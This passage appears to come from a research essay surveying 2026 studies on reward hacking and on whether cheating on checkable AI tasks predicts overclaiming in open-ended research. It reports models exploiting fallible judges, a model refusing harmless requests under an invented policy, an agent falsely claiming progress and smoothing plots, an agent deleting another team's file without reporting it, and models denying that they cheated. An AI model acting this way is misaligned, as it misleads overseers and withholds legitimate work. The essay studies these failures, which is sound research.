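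The penalty's benefit did not carry over as well from software repair to resource allocation. The penalised model committed 17 profitable violations in 62 attempts, compared with 20 for the original, and each model broke some rule in 39. The penalty also requires a reliable record of violations during training, so developers could not apply it directly where nobody can recognise the failure. They could apply it to checkable work and hope that the benefit spreads.

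### How uncheckable were the test tasks?

Most of the test tasks were different from the training tasks without being uncheckable:

| Test task | How researchers recognised the failure | How close it is to uncheckable work |
|---|---|---|
| New exploits in coding or chess | Commands, code or the state of the game | Checkable |
| Shen's resource and release tasks | A log of every rule violation | Checkable |
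| Questions that require missing tools or later facts | A confident answer had no basis | Resembles overclaiming, but researchers knew the answer was unsupported |
| Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague | An AI judge looked for a known kind of misconduct | No answer key, but the misconduct is easy to describe |
| Questions about power and human values | An AI judge rated the answer | No single right answer, but no substantial work to assess |

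The two fictional scenarios, like the audits Leike relies on, test for misconduct that is easy to recognise in a transcript. After learning to cheat on code, a model could choose flattering measures or play down unfavourable experiments more often without scoring worse on either scenario.

Even the spread of cheating to other checkable subjects needs more study. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which trained models in an environment designed to isolate reward hacking, says it is an open question whether the hacking generalizes beyond code. Taylor and colleagues' writing tasks were part of the training data, so they don't show whether cheating spreads to subjects outside it.

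The questions about missing tools come closest to testing for the research agent's kind of overclaiming. Wang and colleagues could detect overclaiming on these questions because they knew which tools the model lacked. None of these experiments trained a model to cheat on code and then had experts compare its open-ended research reports with the records of what it had done.

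## Do models exploit fallible judges in the same way when the work is open-ended?

A model can learn to exploit the judge of its open-ended work even if it has never cheated on a test. Developers now often train models on such work by having an AI judge score it against a list of criteria. Several studies from 2026 compared these scores with those of stronger judges.

### Training with rubrics

The list of criteria for a question is called a rubric. For a question about a common elbow injury in small children, it might ask for the usual age range, an explanation of why older children rarely get the injury, and a brief answer. During reinforcement learning, the judge decides which criteria each of the model's answers meets. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

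R = Σₖ wₖsₖ / Σₖ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets it and 0 if not. If the three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer judged to meet only the first and last earns 0.7.

The judge has to grade every attempt, so developers have a reason to choose a cheap one. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, only for periodic checks. Comparing two such judges on the same answers and the same rubrics gives the proxy-reference gap:

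Gap(t) = T(t) − F(t)

T(t) is the average score the training judge gives at step t of training, and F(t) is the average score the stronger reference judge gives. A gap between T and F at a single step may mean only that one judge is more lenient. It is more worrying if T keeps rising while F stalls or falls, because the model may be learning to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers.

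### Which loopholes a model finds

Exploitation is easier to study in mathematics, where researchers know the right answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only source of reward. A separate checker, hidden from the model, recorded which answers were correct.

Judges of this kind sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. Lyu and colleagues wanted to predict which of 14 such patterns a model would exploit first. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates:

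Exposure = p × f

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that consist of the pattern, and f is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Each training step used 256 answers, so 256 times the exposure is the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start. The rates in this example are invented:

| Pattern | p | f | Rewarded exploits per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare claim to be correct | 6% | 10% | 1.5 |
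| A lone "{" | 3% | 60% | 4.6 |
| "Thought process:" | 1% | 90% | 2.3 |

The model should exploit "{" first, although it produces the bare claim more often and the judge accepts "Thought process:" more readily.

The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges, and the model exploited its judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern that the model exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest f in only six of these runs and the highest p in only two. Models also came to exploit patterns sooner when their exposure was higher.

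A more accurate judge was not necessarily harder to exploit. One judge was 98% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, and the judge it was developed from was 93% accurate. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, while the other accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three.

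Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and also concluded that the harm from a judge's errors depends less on how common the errors are than on whether the model can find and repeatedly trigger them. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and the model still scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% without the errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), by contrast, a model trained with a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing a "python" trigger reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

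### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions for ten further runs before starting them. Four of these repeated an earlier run with one pattern blocked, and exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of them. In the fourth, the judge accepted 30% of answers with the predicted pattern, barely more than the 26% it accepted overall, so training put little pressure on the model to use it.

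The other six runs included only two patterns each, chosen so that exposure predicted a different winner from either p or f. In all six, exposure correctly predicted the winner and the range of steps in which exploitation began. But it predicts only the first exploit, and in three of these runs the other pattern later replaced the winner.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The benefit of an accepted answer is:

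A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Here q is the share of answers that the judge accepts. On hard problems, judges accepted about 21%, which gives a benefit of 1.8. On easy problems, they accepted about 64%, and the benefit was 0.7. This fits the earlier comparison of honest and faked work, in which faking helps more when honest success is rare. But the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

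Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns because only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained any of them, too few for exploitation to begin within a 300-step run. They added the patterns to the examples on which they first fine-tuned the model. The patterns made up about a quarter of those examples in most runs, and 3% to 3.8% in the six runs with two patterns. The study is therefore good evidence about which loophole a model comes to exploit when it can readily find several, but not about how often ordinary training makes them that easy to find. Models can find exploits without this help. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten mathematics runs collapsed after the model discovered one, mostly by giving empty answers.

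### Medicine and science

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same problem in open-ended medical and scientific questions, without planting any exploits. They trained Qwen models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both.

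At regular intervals, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

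The 65% refers only to new credits, not to everything the judge had accepted. This rate could rise even if the model were not getting better at exploiting the judge, because once real improvement slowed, the judge's ordinary mistakes would make up more of the new credits. But the answers also seem to have gotten worse. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

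Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. The examples here are invented:

| Judge's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the usual dose and the maximum, and the answer gives only the usual dose |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, and the answer says only to avoid it |
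| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a warning about liver damage, and the answer mentions side effects in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the share in each category was nearly the same for both and changed little between subjects or during training. The categories came from GPT-5.4's descriptions of each error, so another classifier might divide the errors differently. Still, the result suggests that a better judge makes the same kinds of errors less often.

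Yang and colleagues saw a clearer decline when they tested models on questions from outside the training set. In medicine, the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%, while the score from Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. The gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, Sonnet's score fell 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

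The researchers suspected that such templates worked because the same criteria counted at every step, so they tried leaving out a random set of criteria each time, a method they call rubric dropout. With about half the criteria left out, the largest model's average reference score late in training was 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science. This supports their explanation, but gaps of 38 points in medicine and 30 points in science remained.

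### When the rubric is the problem

A model can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model to the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.9 points lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

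The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward answers for including specific content. In a sample of 500 questions, criteria for including content carried 90% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or other faults carried 9%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of content criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria they met fell slightly. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether changing the weights would prevent the decline. Training with the strong judge reduced the loss in overall quality but did not eliminate it.

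Rubrics can also reward false confidence. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. A generated rubric gave the answer "0.0%" full marks on one criterion, on the grounds that no trials had been done. An answer that asserted this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

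Across 150 such questions, a model told to get a high score exploited 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model had written them. On 45 of the harder questions, it exploited none of the rubrics that followed the researchers' own statements of what the evidence allowed. The exploited rubrics rewarded conclusions that the evidence did not support, so this failure is close to the research agent's overclaiming. But the attacking model could read the rubric and was told to exploit it. The experiment also involved no training, so it shows that these loopholes exist, but not that a model would find them by trial and error.

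### Is it the same mechanism?

In both mathematics and open-ended work, training reinforced bad answers that the judge accepted, as expected from the shared incentive described earlier. These studies don't show that a single disposition causes both failures, because none of them trained a model to exploit a mathematics judge and then tested it on medical questions.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of exposure in open-ended work. The researchers added a bonus to a judge's score when an answer had a particular feature. They tested four features (certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise), each in instruction following and in health care. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The researchers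 suspect that it missed the bonus in the other two because it rarely produced the rewarded features, which is what low exposure would predict.

Among the six, however, exploitation began earlier when the feature had tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps, a factor that exposure does not capture. In health care, for example, the model began exploiting the bonus for blessings at step 68 and the one for self-praise only at step 460. Lyu and colleagues' patterns could not show this effect because they contained no real mathematics. An open-ended answer can be both helpful and flattering, so training may reinforce the flattery along with the helpfulness.

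The exploits also look different. In mathematics, one empty pattern usually took over a run, while in medicine and science all three types of judge error grew together. A single broad habit of writing long answers that touch on every likely topic could explain this growth, since such answers would invite all three errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. If so, researchers would need to measure the habit rather than each type of error, and nobody has yet tested whether the habit's exposure predicts when exploitation begins.

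No one has shown that exposure predicts exploitation where there is no ground truth. Researchers can count how often a model produces a pattern in any kind of work, but to measure f they must also know which accepted answers are bad. A lone "{" is obviously a bad answer to any question, but a polished argument can reach the wrong conclusion without being obviously bad. Researchers could use a stronger judge to estimate f, but the prediction would then depend on that judge's mistakes.

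### Using one fallible judge to expose another

The same circularity affects every proxy-reference gap in open-ended work. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but they could not rule out errors that the panel shared with the training judges, and a bad answer that both accept produces no gap.

Shared errors are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges. A standard formula shows how this can happen:

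N = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges, ρ is the average correlation between their errors, and N is the equivalent number of independent judges. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.44 reduces N to 2. Choosing judges from different companies may not help much, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found them about as correlated as judges from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

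Yang and colleagues reply that the reference judge does not have to be right for the gap to be informative. Suppose its score is the true quality Q plus a fixed bias b:

F(t) = Q(t) + b

The bias cancels when researchers compare two points in training, so the reference score F falls only if quality Q falls. If quality drops from 60 to 50 and the bias stays at 10, the reference score drops from 70 to 60. Yang and colleagues therefore base their conclusions only on the two scores moving in opposite directions, not on the size of the gap.

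They acknowledge that this fails if the judge's bias changes as the model's answers change. If quality stayed at 60 but the judge became harsher towards a new style, so that its bias moved from 10 to −5, the judge's score would fall from 70 to 55 and give a false alarm. Such a shift probably doesn't fully explain their results, because the late answers contain templates and placeholder lists.

Their caution about the size of the gap is justified. Qin and colleagues took 45 of their exploited and unexploited cases, kept the rubrics, answers and scores fixed, and changed only the model that decided whether each answer went beyond the evidence. The measured rate of exploitation was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6.

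Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers given the rubric, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to answer as it would with the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's best score. Developers could use it to decide when to stop training, but the evidence that it works is its agreement with the panel.

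A changing bias can also hide a decline. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a real case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, then used them to train other models, with GPT-OSS-120B as the reference. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the usual gap appeared between their scores and the reference scores. When the judges were trained to reason using GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, both sets of scores rose together, so the training appeared to succeed.

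The answers were in fact worthless. One model had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that forbade them and add a note praising its own refusal. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept accepting these answers even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The researchers discovered the strategy by reading the answers themselves. They inspected more than 100, and all of them used it.

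## Do automatic checks and expert judgement find the same failures?

Liu and colleagues discovered their model's trick only by reading its answers, which is slow. Some work gets both an automatic score and an expert's verdict, so researchers can compare the two to see whether the failures that tests catch help predict those that only an expert notices.

### Code that passes its tests

Software projects suit this comparison because they already use both automatic checks and expert judgement. A programmer who wants to change an open-source project submits the proposed changes as a pull request. Automatic tests run on the pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the code.

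In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the original developers' tests, and it passed them 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged none ready to merge.

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
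|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were informative about the main function, but attempts that passed had the other problems about as often as attempts that failed. With only four passing attempts, one different verdict would change a figure in the last column by 25 percentage points. The problems in the passing attempts were fairly small. METR roughly estimated that a person could make a passing attempt mergeable in 26 minutes, about a third of the time the whole task had taken.

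In the follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four real maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%.

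METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model whose code the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, merge rates averaged 24 points below test pass rates. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers' inconsistency lowers the acceptance rates of human and AI code by the same proportion.

Maintainers had three main reasons for rejecting code that passed the tests: it was badly written, it broke something else in the project, or it did not solve the problem. Better tests could catch many cases of the last two, so only part of the disagreement between tests and maintainers comes from qualities that are hard to test. The reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its passing code had not solved the problem.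 GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than code from Anthropic's models.

These differences affected which models looked best. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Time horizon according to tests | According to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
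| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' judgement. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.46, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Random orders would agree at least that well about one time in five, so five models are too few to show whether the tests predict the maintainers' ranking. METR also warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length.

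It is unclear why the agents wrote code that was rejected. They had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better instructions might remove many of the problems. An agent that writes unsuitable code because nobody explained the project's standards is not overclaiming. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations of models have since replaced it. OpenAI also stopped recommending the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) because of contamination, meaning that models may have seen its tasks in training.

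### Research work graded by hand

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested newer models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October study with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average.

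*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for newer models. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. In the hand grading, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Their predecessors were also close on the index, but they tied in the hand grading. Two models that nearly tie on benchmarks can therefore get the same score in hand grading or very different ones.

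The index also hides differences between checkable subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) similarly rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields but call it bad at software engineering. Benchmarks and experts may therefore disagree about which model is better because they sampled different subjects, rather than because one set of tasks was harder to check.

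The choice of tasks also partly explains why no model succeeded on any of them. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

Across the two rounds, the graders found failures that a benchmark score would not have revealed:

- In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.
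- Models proposed promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could carry out.
- Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to communicate its point.
- In research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble recognising which results mattered most.
- Models preferred their own output to human work that was better.

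The pilot experiment is the case most like a research agent reaching a false conclusion in work that nobody can check. A reviewer could catch the error without knowing the tested models' true abilities, because the records showed that the runs had ended without an answer. But the records don't show whether GPT-6 Astra overlooked the flaw or recognised it and reported a finding anyway. If it overlooked the flaw, the failure is a lack of ability, and a coding agent's false claims of success would be poor evidence about it.

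### A physicist checks every step

In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026), a Harvard physics professor, describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a whole research paper using only text prompts. The paper aimed to correct a prediction about the debris from particle collisions at a point where the usual approximations break down. Schwartz chose a calculation he was confident he could do himself. The work took two weeks and more than 110 drafts, and he considers the paper valuable.

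After three days Claude had produced a professional-looking draft with plots that matched expectations. Schwartz read it closely and found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. Later, when Claude plotted a band showing the uncertainty in the prediction, it left out one source of uncertainty because the effect seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. The correct plot in the final paper looks similar, so nobody could have told the two apart by appearance.

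His account includes failures that would require very different kinds of checking:

| What Claude did | What a reviewer would need to detect it |
|---|---|
| Announced that it was ready for the next stage after 7 of 14 tasks | The list of tasks |
| Put formulas in the draft that did not match its own notes | The notes |
| Dropped a source of uncertainty and smoothed a curve | A record of how it made the plot |
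| Wrote a "verification" that used coefficients not in the paper | The paper and time to compare them |
| Built the paper on a formula taken from a different physical system | Expert knowledge and hours of work |
| Missed terms that GPT and Gemini also missed when checking | Expert knowledge |

The first four resemble failures in coding, and Greenblatt saw the same model skip parts of both coding and research projects. Someone who knew that coding agents overclaim could have predicted these four and would have known to compare the draft with the records. The wrong formula was the most serious error in the project because every later result depended on it, but it looked natural and Schwartz did not spot it at first. Nothing suggests that the model was hiding the error, and a search for overclaiming alone would have missed it.

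Claude did not think to use some of the available checks. Physicists routinely test whether a new formula reduces to known results in simple cases, and each such test that Schwartz requested exposed mistakes. Once he named a test, Claude could run it in about five minutes. The tests had clear results, but knowing which ones to ask for took expertise.

Schwartz's evidence comes from one project with one model, and he had no automatic score to compare with his own judgement. It shows that overclaiming can occur in expert research, but not how often it does.

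### Does the same failure rank models the same way everywhere?

If a single tendency to overclaim caused false reports in both coding and research, and models differed in how strongly they had it, the models that overclaim most in coding should usually overclaim most in research. But some rankings change even between two checkable kinds of work. In Xu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived more often than Claude Sonnet 5 when using tools but less often when coding.

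Researchers could compare sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, across a wider range of questions. Schwartz saw it in physics when he pressed Claude for long enough that it gave the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it could justify that answer. On factual questions, researchers can count how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Personal questions, such as who was right in a quarrel, have no answer key, but researchers can present the same quarrel from each person's side. If the model tells both people they were entirely right, at least one of those answers must be wrong.

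The two measures might rank models differently even if the same tendency caused both kinds of failure. A model that knows a subject well may keep its answer because it is sure of the facts, but that knowledge would not help it with a quarrel. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare models that were equally confident before the user objected.

A model's preference for its own work raises a similar difficulty. Where the answers are known, researchers can measure bias as:

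B = P(accept | own answer, wrong) − P(accept | other answer, wrong)

Each P is the probability that the judge accepts a wrong answer, either its own or another's. If a judge accepts 40% of its own wrong answers and 25% of others', B is 15 percentage points. The formula leaves out correct answers, so a judge that solves problems well doesn't get a higher B for rightly accepting its own work.

Epoch's graders had no answer key when they found that models preferred their own output, so the finding depends on the graders' judgement that the human work was better. The preference could reflect a lack of ability rather than favouritism. A model that can't detect that a crowded chart is confusing will both draw such charts and rate them highly. In that case, correcting a bias measured on mathematics answers would not help.

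### Cheating rates from 25 scenarios

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

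GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the news site InternetUA, lists more results from the tracker, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A model's average cheating rate doesn't show how its cheating was spread across the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and almost never in the other 24 would average about the same as Fable 5.2's 4.1%. But the averages do allow some conclusions about individual scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate is 62 points above GPT-6.2 Astra's, so the differences across all the scenarios add up to 25 × 62 = 1,550 points. Each scenario can contribute at most 100 points, so Flash must have cheated more often than Astra in at least 16 of the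 25.

The same calculation for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Fable 5.2 guarantees only that Hydrogen cheated more often in at least four scenarios. Fable 5.2 could have cheated more often in many of the others. So the models at the two ends of the table keep their order across most scenarios, but establishing whether the models in between do would require the rate for each scenario, not just the averages.

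Other experiments suggest that how often a model cheats depends heavily on its circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. The effect carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. How a model ranks on cheating when it works alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it ranks in a team.

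The rates also depend on how researchers detect cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and builds loopholes into tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one. This provides ground truth for the planted loopholes but not for other shortcuts.

A test can also measure two failures in the same run. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute, and that most would not admit it when asked. The denials resemble overclaiming in a research report more than the cheating does, but the institute could tell they were false only because it already knew that the models had cheated.

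### What a correlation across models can show

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports Gray Swan's results alongside the inference in that title, that such cheating signals worse trouble where the stakes are higher. One way to test an inference of this kind is to see whether models that fail more often in one setting also fail more often in another. A simple model shows how much a correlation between the two could reveal. Let each AI model's failure rates be:

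X = a + G + C

Y = b + G + U

The symbols have the following meanings:

- X is the failure rate on checkable tasks, and Y is the rate on tasks that only experts can judge.
- a and b are the average rates for all models.
- G is how far a particular model departs from the average because of something that affects both kinds of task.
- C and U are departures that affect only the checkable or only the expert-judged tasks.

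If G, C and U vary independently from model to model, the correlation between X and Y is:

r = V(G) / √[(V(G) + V(C)) × (V(G) + V(U))]

V is the variance between models. If all three variances are 9, r is 9/18, or 0.5.

A high correlation shows that some shared influence exists but doesn't identify it. G could reflect general ability or similar training instead of a shared disposition, as could the single factor that Petrova and Burden found. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Models from one company share data, methods and staff, so 20 models provide far fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence.

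A low correlation doesn't prove separate causes either. Suppose one flaw in training makes every model overclaim to almost the same degree. That flaw raises a and b but hardly changes G. If V(G) falls to 1 while the other variances stay at 9, r falls to 0.1, even though the shared flaw may produce most of the failures in both kinds of task.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's scenarios but did worse in Epoch's hand grading. These results are compatible, since an agent can follow every rule and still produce a poor research plan. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, but the comparison is a reason not to treat a low cheating rate as a sign of good judgement.

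A correlation can help with prediction even when its cause is unknown. If many earlier models that edited tests also wrote misleading reports, a laboratory has reason to inspect the reports of a new model that edits tests. The prediction becomes less reliable once developers penalise edited tests, because tampering can then fall without reports becoming more honest.

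## What would confirm or refute an extrapolation?

A correlation across models can't establish that two failures share a cause. Experiments on a single model can come closer, because researchers can change one thing and see what else changes. Suppose a laboratory has caught its coding agent overclaiming and wants to know whether the same mechanism operates when the agent does research. Six kinds of test could help:

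| Test | Supports a shared mechanism | Counts against it | Leaves the matter open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a prediction in advance | The research rate is close to the one predicted from coding and far from a rival prediction | The rate is close to the rival prediction | Both predictions allow the result |
| Wait for the answer | The agent overclaims in the same circumstances as in coding, such as after an unfavourable result | It reports unfavourable results accurately | Its wrong conclusions could be honest mistakes |
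| Withhold an expert's answer from the overseer | Overclaims cluster where the overseer can't notice them | They are as common where the overseer can notice them | The experts disagree about which claims are false |
| Change only the check | Overclaiming takes the same form with and without a check, even if its rate differs | It appears in only one version | The agent doesn't believe that the check is missing |
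| Repair the failure in coding | Overclaiming also falls in research, and an unrelated repair has no such effect | It falls only in coding | It falls after almost any repair |
| Measure the model's internal activity | A signal found in coding also accompanies overclaims in research, but not honest errors | Overclaims occur without the signal | The signal may track something else, such as wording |

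### Predictions recorded in advance

If a laboratory reads the agent's research reports before interpreting its coding results, it can usually find an interpretation that fits both. Recording a prediction beforehand prevents this, but the prediction has to be one that could plausibly turn out false. "The agent will sometimes overclaim in research" is too weak because it would come true under almost any explanation of the coding results.

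Lyu and colleagues' forecasts of which loophole a model would exploit first were risky in this sense. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, made similar predictions about when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short program and says whether it is correct. If it reports a bug, it must give an input on which the program fails, and a checker tests that input. If it calls the program correct, it gets paid without any check. Calling a buggy program correct is therefore a bluff that always pays. Training should favour honesty when:

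pr / b > 1

Here b is the reward for the bluff, r is the reward for a confirmed bug, and p is the probability that the model's attempt to show a bug succeeds. If p is 0.7, r must be at least 1.43 times b.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured p before training and tested the rule in seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, where the answer that always earned a reward was "I don't know". No run above the threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing, but in six of the seven conditions, some runs below it did. The rule's success across such different tasks is good evidence for a shared incentive, though not for a single disposition.

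Before one set of runs had finished, they also recorded a prediction that each of the three runs had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering its honesty. None recovered. This is weak support, because those figures implied a 66% to 88% chance that all three would fail, and a cruder theory that such runs never recover would have predicted the same result. The forecast also included a riskier prediction that these runs would stay more honest than matching runs with random rewards, which was correct from step 60 onwards.

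### Answers that arrive later, or that only experts have

Bowkis and colleagues propose using research finished after a model's training data ends as a source of delayed answers. They note that weaker models with earlier cutoffs could be tested on more of this research. They also suggest giving an agent the meeting notes, drafts and code from a completed project and having it continue the work, which would test its judgement partway through as well as its conclusion. A third proposal is to have agents predict sets of related events, which would show whether they can combine evidence that is not independent, as a safety assessment requires.

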